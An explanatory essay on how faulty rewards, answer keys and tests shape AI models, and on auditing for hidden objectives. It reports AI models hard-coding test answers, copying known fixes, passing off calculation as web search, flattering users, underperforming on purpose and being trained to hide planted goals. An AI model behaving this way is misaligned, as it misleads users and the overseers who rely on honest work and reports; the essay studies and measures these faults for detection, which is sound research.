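Mentions of goblins had become more common with successive models, and OpenAI suspected that the training for personalities was the cause. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare the scores of answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with "goblin" or "gremlin" and without either word. Keeping the task the same matters because a fantasy story is more likely than tax advice to mention goblins and may also score higher for other reasons.

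Suppose a model is asked why a program runs slowly. In one answer, the cause is a cache that is too small, and the answer scores 0.60 on the Nerdy reward. In another, the cause is a little goblin that keeps emptying the cache, and the answer scores 0.70. This pair alone is weak evidence that the goblin raised the score, because the second answer may be clearer in other ways. If answers with goblins score higher across many tasks, either the word or something that usually comes with it probably raises the reward.

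The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It gave higher scores to answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. A reward with no such tendency would be expected to do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't state how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21 (16 of 21). A fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time. Checking many reward signals would raise the odds of finding one such result by chance. But this reward belonged to the same personality that produced most of the goblins, which makes a coincidence much less likely.

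The percentage does not show how much extra reward answers with goblins received, or whether the word itself raised the reward. Those answers may have been more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The investigators could separate these effects by replacing "goblin" with "fault" in a finished answer and scoring it again, but OpenAI's account does not mention such a test. OpenAI's conclusion that it had unknowingly given especially high rewards for metaphors with creatures is still well supported, and it would have removed the same signal under either explanation.

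Unlike the reward in the GPT-2 experiment, which had a flipped sign, the Nerdy reward pushed the model towards the intended style, but it scored one easy way of achieving that style too highly. Reading the reward code would probably not have revealed this fault, which became visible only in the scores that actual answers received.

### How the habit reached other settings and GPT-5.5

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as training continued, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without those instructions. For example, if the rate doubled from 20 to 40 per 1,000 answers with the instructions, it might double from 2 to 4 per 10,000 without them.

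Each personality setting gives different instructions to the same network, so training that makes goblins more likely in one setting can make them more likely in all of them. OpenAI presents the parallel increase as evidence of this transfer. Training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would have provided stronger evidence but cost far more.

The habit could then pass to later models, because OpenAI uses some of the answers that models write during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If highly rated answers mention goblins more often, the examples will too, and a model that learns from them will start with a stronger habit. In a hypothetical case, 10 of every 1,000 answers mention a goblin, and the reward doubles this to 20. If the next model learns from those answers, it may start at 20 even without the reward, and the same reward could take it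 to 40.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never had this personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5's training had started before the company found the cause, and a search of the model's fine-tuning data turned up many examples with those words. The model had also picked up a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate.

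OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. Such a filter has to keep legitimate uses of words like "frog", or it will also remove good answers about biology. It also catches only the words on its list, so OpenAI had to search for related creatures as well.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI staff noticed the goblins as soon as they tried the model in Codex. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for a unicorn drawn in text characters, he got something closer to a goblin. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction suppressed the habit but did not remove it from the model, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the goblins back.

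### Faint habits that do harm

One answer praising a café for soggy cereal was enough to show that something was wrong with GPT-4o. A single goblin in an answer was harmless and could be charming, so the fault became apparent only when somebody counted how often the word appeared. This habit was easy to investigate compared with other subtle ones, because "goblin" is a rare word that a computer can search for, and it looks odd enough in an answer about software for people to mention it to colleagues.

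A harmful habit might have no telltale word like "goblin". Suppose people describe a mild symptom, and the old model advises 90% of them to see a doctor, while the new one advises 88%. Each answer that leaves out the advice might look reasonable, since many mild symptoms don't need a doctor. But over a million conversations, 20,000 fewer people would get the advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 3,800 relevant answers from each model. That is not many for a company of OpenAI's size, but someone would first have to think of comparing how often the models give this particular advice.

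The steps that exposed the goblins would still work on this habit. Instead of counting words, the investigators could have a language model sort the answers by whether they recommend seeing a doctor. They could then split the results by setting and check whether any reward signal scored answers higher without the recommendation. The sorting has to be accurate, because applying a slightly stricter standard to the second model's answers could produce a 2-point change by itself.

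The milder flattery that remained after the April 2025 rollback may be a real example. It was not absurd enough to force another withdrawal, and the March version became ChatGPT's default again. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many crises the March version contributed to, or how many a less agreeable model would have prevented. But OpenAI could not judge the danger from average ratings, because a few dozen people among hundreds of millions would barely affect them.

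GPT-5.1 had another fault that was hard to notice, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this to users as a search. According to a passage from OpenAI, reposted by the forum user Jayjader, a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools caused this habit, which accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after launch. The calculation could still be correct, so users had little reason to suspect that no search had taken place.

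OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that can find such habits earlier. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then look for known and new unwanted behaviour. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates typically differed from the actual rates after release by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI retrospectively applied the method to GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, which it could have caught this way before the launch. A simulation with GPT-5.6 Sol found none.

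Real conversations are more likely to reveal unexpected habits than test questions, which people write with particular faults in mind. The graders still have to recognise a habit as unwanted, and a few mentions of goblins might not have seemed like a problem to them. The method also replaces only one answer per conversation, so it could miss flattery that builds up over many turns, although OpenAI's preliminary experiments with several turns brought no meaningful improvement. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, but a habit just below that limit could still appear almost 5,000 times in a billion messages.

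## Faulty answer keys and tests, and coding agents that exploit them

Pictures often come with labels, mathematics problems with final answers, and programming tasks with test suites, which are sets of small programs that run the submitted code and check its results. Each of these serves as an answer key. The key is only a measure until developers train a system on it or choose the version that scores highest on it. The key, including its mistakes, then becomes the target.

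A faulty answer key can reject right answers, which hides a system's real ability and rewards it for guessing what the key's author expected. It can also accept wrong answers, which rewards a system for work it hasn't done. Audits of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) have found both faults, sometimes in the same benchmark.

### Label errors in well-known test sets

Developers usually choose between models by their accuracy on a test set, and for years most developers treated the labels in the standard sets as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten of these image, text and audio sets. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The table shows five of the ten sets.

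| Dataset | Examples | Suspected errors that people confirmed | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 10,000 | 20% | 0.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 55% | 2.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (quick sketches) | 50.4 million | 75% | 10.12% |

A program picked out suspicious examples. Five paid online workers then reviewed each one and chose the original label, the program's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted an error if fewer than three of the five supported the original label. For QuickDraw and one other very large set, the workers checked only a random sample of the suspicious examples. Nobody checked the examples the program had not flagged, so the true error rates could be higher.

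Some of these errors have no obvious correction. The workers agreed on the program's suggested label for 1,428 of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet. For most of the others, they saw both the originally labeled object and the suggested one, saw neither, or could not agree.

Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models the researchers compared on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. But on the mislabelled pictures, large models matched the wrong labels more often than small models did, and the right labels less often. The large models had apparently learned the labellers' systematic mistakes from the training data, as one would expect if the answer key is the target. The researchers calculated that if mislabelled examples in ImageNet had been 6% more prevalent, the small network ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. In that case, a developer who saw only the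 original labels would have chosen the worse model.

### Confident learning on ten photographs

The program used confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed in *Confident Learning* to find wrong labels by comparing each label with a model's prediction. The model must not have been trained on an example whose label it is used to check, because it could have memorised that label. The researchers therefore divide the data into, for example, four parts, and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other three.

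The simplest rule would be to flag every example for which the model favours a different label. This works badly when a model is much surer of some classes than of others. Confident learning instead gives each class j its own threshold:

t_j = average predicted probability of class j among the examples labelled j

If an example reaches the threshold for a class, the method counts it as probably belonging to that class. If it reaches several thresholds, the method takes the class with the highest probability, and if it reaches none, the method leaves it out of the count.

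Suppose the designer of the mug-moving robot has ten photographs of mugs, six labelled "whole" and four labelled "cracked". The model was trained on few cracked mugs, so it rarely gives "cracked" a high probability.

| Given label | Predicted probability of "whole" | Predicted probability of "cracked" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 96%, 94%, 92%, 90%, 86%, 52% | 4%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 14%, 48% |
| Cracked | 40%, 45%, 55%, 92% | 60%, 55%, 45%, 8% |

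The threshold for "whole" is the average of the six figures in the first row, which is 85%. The threshold for "cracked" is the average of 60%, 55%, 45% and 8%, which is 42%. The last mug labelled "whole" has a 48% chance of being cracked, which is above 42%, so it is probably cracked. The last mug labelled "cracked" has a 92% chance of being whole, which is above 85%, so it is probably whole. The method sorts the ten photographs into a table called the confident joint:

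| | Probably whole | Probably cracked |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "whole" | 5 | 1 |
| Labelled "cracked" | 1 | 3 |

The estimated error rate is 2 in 10. If the method had left out some photographs, it would have scaled up each row to match the number of photographs with that label.

The simplest rule would have missed the mug with a 48% chance of being cracked, because the model gave it a higher chance of being whole. It would instead have flagged the mug labelled "cracked" that had a 45% chance of being cracked, which is normal for cracked mugs under this model. The method also doesn't need exact probabilities, since it would have flagged the mug wrongly labelled "whole" at any crack probability of 42% or more.

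Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, confident learning identifies exactly which labels are wrong. One condition is that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, not on the individual picture. Real pictures often break this condition, since labellers are more likely to overlook a hairline crack than a missing handle. On CIFAR-10, people confirmed only 54 of the 275 suspected errors, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise found a mismatch between the errors that people recognised in this dataset and those the method flagged. Confident learning is therefore most useful for choosing which pictures people should check. On ImageNet, it reduced that number from 50,000 to 5,440.

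It also can't detect when a label accurately records the wrong thing. For example, it would flag nothing in the health-care algorithm's cost data if those data were perfectly accurate.

### Programming tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. In each task, a model receives a software project and a description of a fault, and has to repair the code without seeing the tests. The programmers who made the original repairs wrote the tests to check those particular repairs, so the tests may fail a different solution that works equally well.

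OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older version to remove unfair ones. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the audited problems.

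This gives a minimum for the whole benchmark:

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 flawed problems, and 82 ÷ 500 = 16.4%

The true share may be higher because nobody audited the other 362 problems. Few of their tests can be impossible to pass, since o3 could solve those problems reliably. But most tests that accept wrong code would be in this group, because a model passes such tests easily.

In 49 of the 82 flawed problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test, for example, loaded a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. Any repair that used another name failed, even if it otherwise worked. In another 26, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had repaired three, and the tests covered all three. The other seven problems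 had various other flaws.

A model can still pass such tests if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark, and all three reproduced details of some original fixes or task descriptions. The projects are public, so the models had probably seen them in training. The benchmark therefore measured memorization as well as programming skill, and the flawed tests increased the effect of memorization on scores.

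OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By July 2026 OpenAI had audited this benchmark too and withdrawn its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinion before they saw the automatic analysis, and found 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers were more likely than the AI agents to notice tests that would accept an incomplete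 repair. They chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

The score of 80.3% is higher than the sound tasks alone could produce. It amounts to about 587 solved tasks, but the AI agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers only 482. The best models must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 if the engineers are right. Some of these tasks had tests that were too lenient, and on others the models presumably guessed or remembered what the tests required.

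The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes an outside audit of the whole benchmark that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate is higher, but it also counts tasks that are too easy to pass. The auditor had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

### Wrong answers in a mathematics benchmark

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The problems are unpublished, so models are less likely to have memorized the answers. But if the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong.

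Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before Epoch AI used it. Epoch AI also arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. But in May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. People then checked the flagged problems, and Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that this version addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the benchmark.

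The 42% may include minor errors, but even a third is far more than 1 in 20. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because if a third of all problems had fatal errors, a random sample of 60 would contain about 20 of them, rather than the three that 1 in 20 implies. The second reviewers probably missed most of the errors. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or even days to solve, so the reviewers may have followed the author's argument instead of working out the answer themselves.

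The correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's announcements. As with the ImageNet labels, the errors affected estimates of how good each model was more than comparisons between models. Because the errors had lowered scores, a company that decides on safety measures once a model reaches a certain score could have acted too late.

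### How an agent passes tests without doing the task

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and supplies two tests: 0 °C should give 32 °F, and 100 °C should give 212 °F. The agent could use the correct formula, multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. It could also write a function that returns 32 for an input of 0, 212 for an input of 100, and nothing for any other input. Both functions pass the tests, but only the first correctly converts other temperatures, such as 20 °C to 68 °F.

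The second version is reward hacking, and the two tests are a hackable proxy for a working converter. A third visible test would hardly help, because the agent could add a third stored answer. Both versions earn the same reward, so training does not discourage the shortcut. If the proper solution is much harder than a simple formula, the agent will find the shortcut more often and training will favour it.

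An agent can also pass by looking up a finished solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories. According to the software company Hyrax (2026), the coding-tool maker Cursor measured how often this happened and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the repair from the change history or the web in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

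The model lost only 14 points, much less than one would expect from the 63%, since retrieved repairs accounted for about 55 of the original 87.1 points. If it still solved the tasks it had solved honestly before, it must have solved about three-quarters of the others without looking anything up. An agent that cheats on a task may therefore be able to solve it honestly.

### How often models exploit a faulty task

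Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In two of them, the model had to solve programming problems where one test expected a wrong answer. In the temperature example, such a test would expect 10 °C to give 51 °F instead of 50. No correct program can pass that test, so a model that passes every test has fitted its code to the faulty one. The model could instead submit correct code that fails the test or, in the standard version, use a command to give up.

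In one of the other settings, the model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The researchers counted a made-up summary of that file as cheating. In another, the model could reach a sales target only by recording invalid sales. A third tested whether a customer service bot sent its feedback link less often to angry customers than to friendly ones.

Every leading model in the study cheated at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. These models are all from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

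The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models, each with an earlier version and a later one that had received reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The later version cheated more in every pair, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a rise from 10% to 27% of attempts is a 170% increase. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because this kind of training uses many coding tasks.

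Part of the increase may come from greater ability, because some earlier versions could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. The researchers also had no access to the leading models' training, so they could not tell whether it had rewarded cheating directly or encouraged a style of reasoning that makes cheating more likely.

Simple instructions helped to varying degrees. When the researchers told the models to skip any task they could not do, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it was 7%. A similar option to skip worked less well for the faulty tests. Explicitly forbidding the exploit reduced invalid sales to almost zero, but developers can only forbid exploits they have thought of.

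Some of this behaviour may not be cheating. A programmer told to make every test pass might reasonably believe the client wants exactly that. The researchers accept that some of their tasks may be ambiguous, but point out that in most settings at least one model rarely cheated, so models could evidently recognise the intended behaviour.

The preceding study measured how often models exploit a fault without being told to, whereas Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, measured how many tests can be exploited at all. They took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks in which agents work through a text-based command line. They then instructed three leading models to pass the tests without solving the tasks as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts, 395 tasks looked exploitable. Further attempts, an AI judge and spot checks by people confirmed 331, or about 18% of the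 original tasks. The share ranged from 13% to 24% across the five benchmarks.

The dataset contains 3,632 successful exploits, and in 62% of them the submitted program passed every test without containing any real logic, like the converter with two stored answers. The researchers had told the models to cheat, but Claude Opus 4.6 still solved the task properly in 42% of its attempts in the final round, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because of that instruction, these figures don't show how often the models would cheat in normal use.

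### Three results for one model

Cheating can also make a measurement almost useless. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) reports detecting a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

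METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated. In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in three, failing in three and cheating in four. The table shows the success rate in this example under three ways of counting, alongside METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol as given by R&D World.

| Cheating counts as | Success rate in the invented example | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
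|---|---|---|
| Failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11.3 hours |
| Nothing (attempt discarded) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 71 hours |
| Success | 7 of 10 (70%) | over 270 hours |

In the invented example, the model's horizon would be under, exactly or over 20 hours, although it did the same work each time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model delivers, but it can understate the model's ability, as Cursor's experiment suggests. Counting cheating as success overstates that ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

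### The cost and error rate of different checks

Developers can look for faults in the test or for cheating in the attempts. The table compares five checks, using figures from the audits above and two other studies. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) tried to repair exploitable tests, and Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small program to recognise cheating.

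| Check | Cost | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Somebody has to write them, but they are cheap to run | No general figure |
| Human review | Five or six engineers per task in OpenAI's audits | Three experts per problem left at least 82 flawed problems among 500 |
| Trying to break a test before use | More than 20 AI attempts per task in *Terminal Wrench* | After repairs, known attacks succeeded 0% of the time on one benchmark and 39% on another |
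| AI judge that reads each attempt | About 1 cent per attempt | Misses 29% of cheating if it wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts |
| Small trained detector | About $0.000001 per attempt | Misses 17% at the same rate of false alarms |

Hidden tests would expose the converter with two stored answers as soon as one test used 20 °C as input. An agent that passes nearly all the visible tests but few of the hidden ones has probably fitted its code to the visible ones. Hidden tests are an independent measure only as long as nobody trains on them or uses them repeatedly to select models. They also don't stop a model from remembering or looking up a solution. Hiding overly strict tests makes the problem worse, because the agent can't find out that they require a function called "get_annotation". Developers can avoid this by stating every required name in the task description.

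Human review can find both kinds of fault, but it is slow. The engineers' review of SWE-bench Pro required 1,430 judgements even after the automatic filter had removed 445 of the 731 tasks, and would have required 3,655 without the filter. Any broken task that the filter missed is still in the benchmark.

Developers can find tests that accept wrong answers by trying to break them before use. In the hacker-fixer loop, one AI model looks for a way to pass a test without doing the task, another repairs the test, and the process repeats. An honest solver must then pass the repaired test, to show that it doesn't block cheating by rejecting every solution. On KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics chips, the success rate of publicly known attacks fell from 62% to 0%, and honest solutions passed as often as before. On Terminal Bench, the attack success rate fell only from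 50% to 39%. The exploits that Bercovich and colleagues found in benchmarks like Terminal Bench were specific to each task, so one repair may protect only one task.

A weaker model can help protect tests against a stronger one. When Gemini 3 Flash searched for weaknesses with access to the tests, the resulting repairs reduced the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at exploiting them from 76% to 0% on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on Terminal Bench. Developers may therefore be able to use current models to prepare tests for more capable ones, though a much stronger model might find exploits that both of these missed.

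Automatic detectors look at the attempts instead of the tests. Belenky and colleagues trained a detector on a laptop in 15 hours, using attempts from *Terminal Wrench*. On tasks it had not seen, it caught 83% of the cheating, compared with 71% for an AI judge on the same data. The comparison somewhat favours the trained detector, because it had learned from similar attempts by the same three models, and a new model might cheat in ways that look different. Both detectors rely heavily on a model's written reasoning and catch much less without it.

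A false alarm rate of 5% causes problems when cheating is rare. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 attempts and cheats in 1,000 of them. The small detector would catch about 830 cheating attempts and wrongly flag 4,950 honest ones, so only about one in seven flagged attempts would involve cheating. If developers used these flags to take away rewards in training, they would mostly penalize honest attempts.

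They could instead run the cheap detector on all 100,000 attempts, for about 10 cents, and send only the 5,780 it flags to the AI judge, for about $58. Running the judge on everything would cost about $1,000. If the two detectors made mistakes independently, both would flag about 590 cheating attempts and 250 honest ones, few enough for people to read a good sample. In practice, both read the same text and will often make the same mistakes, so they would both flag more honest attempts than that.

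All these error rates depend on someone correctly judging which attempts were cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids this difficulty by planting known loopholes in 89 tasks and automatically recording whether an agent uses them. The record is reliable for those loopholes but does not cover any others the tasks may contain.

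## Blind audits that test whether a planted wrong target can be found

Researchers can count exactly how often a coding agent cheats by planting loopholes for it to exploit. Similarly, they plant wrong targets to measure how well investigators find them. Known real incidents include only the faults that somebody found, so researchers can't use them to calculate what share investigators miss. For example, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal after people noticed the odd word, but nobody knows how many other habits went unnoticed.

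Researchers can estimate the share of faults that investigators find by planting a fault in a model and giving it to investigators who don't know what the fault is. Suppose a company's investigators find 15 of 20 planted faults, or 75%, and the company also finds 12 accidental faults in its models in a year. If accidental faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the real total would be about 16, with four still undiscovered. If accidental faults are only half as likely to be found, the total would be about 32, with 20 undiscovered.

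### The auditing game of 2025

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted the kind of target a faulty reward could produce. They trained a language model on synthetic documents, which another model writes to look like ordinary articles or papers. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), these documents described what reward models supposedly prefer, and the trained model then behaved accordingly. Marks and colleagues also trained it to conceal this target.

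Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This was encouraging, but with four teams the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. All four also studied the same model, so we can't infer from this result how they would do with a different fault.

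Marks and colleagues used two methods of questioning the model that get around its training to conceal the goal. They had it write the user's next message instead of its own answer, because the goal it has learned to keep out of its answers may still show in what it writes as the user. They also dropped the chat format and had the model continue a piece of plain text.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that can repeat the same blind audit, unlike a person who already knows the answer, because it starts each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. The agent could chat with the model it was auditing, search the model's training data and inspect its internal activity. In one example, the agent inspected a model's internal activity, suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning it.

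The agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts would achieve about the same rate if someone could always recognise a right answer among them (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%). Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

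### What access to training data makes possible

Anthropic found that two tools were key to identifying the planted goal: inspection of the model's internals, and semantic search of the training data, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording. The goal came from documents in that data, so a good search could lead almost directly to its source. Outside auditors usually have neither tool, so they can talk to a model and notice that it behaves oddly, but will often have to guess why.

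A search of the training data would not expose every fault. It would have found many of the goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, but not the flipped sign in the reward code of OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment. An outside auditor looking for accidental wrong targets therefore needs the reward signals and some scored answers as well as the data. If a company won't share these, its staff could run searches and comparisons that the auditor chooses, though the auditor would then have to trust the results.

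### AuditBench and its 56 models

One model with one planted goal is not enough to compare auditing methods, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. Some of these behaviours could plausibly arise by accident, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, flattering them, or hard-coding the expected answers to programming tests. Others, such as a secret loyalty to a country, are hard to imagine arising that way.

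The researchers planted each behaviour in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They trained some copies on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which the behaviour had appeared.

The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An automated questioner drew out confessions, and another model rewrote those answers to remove anything revealing. The milder version of this training taught the models only to imitate the rewritten answers, while the stricter version also taught them to avoid the original confessions. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of concealing it gave four models for each behaviour.

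The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, writing the user's message, or choosing the first words of the answer | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% |
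| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The questioning methods helped only when a helper model did much of the work. On its own, the agent never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the attempts where it was available. Honesty steering adds a pattern to the model's internal activity that should make its answers more honest. But steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false admissions.

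Petri's summaries helped the agent find some planted targets but hindered it on others, so an average can hide their usefulness. With the summaries, the agent identified models that deferred to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them. But it identified models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and asked fewer questions of its own.

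How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but in 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stricter kind. Plain-text continuation with a helper reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models. This tool's overall rate was 58.0%, and all four groups are the same size, so it must have averaged about 31% on the two conversation-trained groups. A model that has learned its behaviour from documents tends to reproduce similar documents when it continues plain text, which would explain the difference.

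Finding a clue was often easier than interpreting it. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can name. In the models that stored test answers, it found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent saw these features but asked only general questions about puzzles and code. For another behaviour, a bias against AI regulation, the same tool raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 attempts, because the features pointed to a topic it could ask about directly.

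The three best tools work without access to the training data or the model's internals, which makes them more practical for outsiders. However, auditors must be able to control the exact text that goes into the model, which they can't do through an ordinary chat window. A company could give auditors this access without revealing how it built the model.

The later paper *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83–91% with a new form of honesty steering, compared with 42–44% without steering. The poor result in the table may therefore be due more to how the first steering tool was built than to a flaw in the idea of steering. But the new test covered only the document-trained models, which were already the easier ones.

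*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested whether 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B showed their planted behaviours. A model passed if it showed its behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen. Only seven passed, so an investigator who finds nothing in one of the other six may have had very little to find. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all the larger Llama models showed their planted behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

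### Audits that include harmless models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would report a fault in a sound model. Investigators can also make ten guesses per attempt without penalty, whereas a developer would have to follow up all ten. Two other tests included both faulty and harmless models. Both used deliberate misbehaviour, but their results are also relevant to accidental faults.

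*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the harder audit, which the UK AI Security Institute ran. One team prepared five models, two of which performed worse in ability tests than they could. The team also gave models harmless oddities, such as a fondness for double negatives, to mislead the investigators. After up to 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged the other three. With up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

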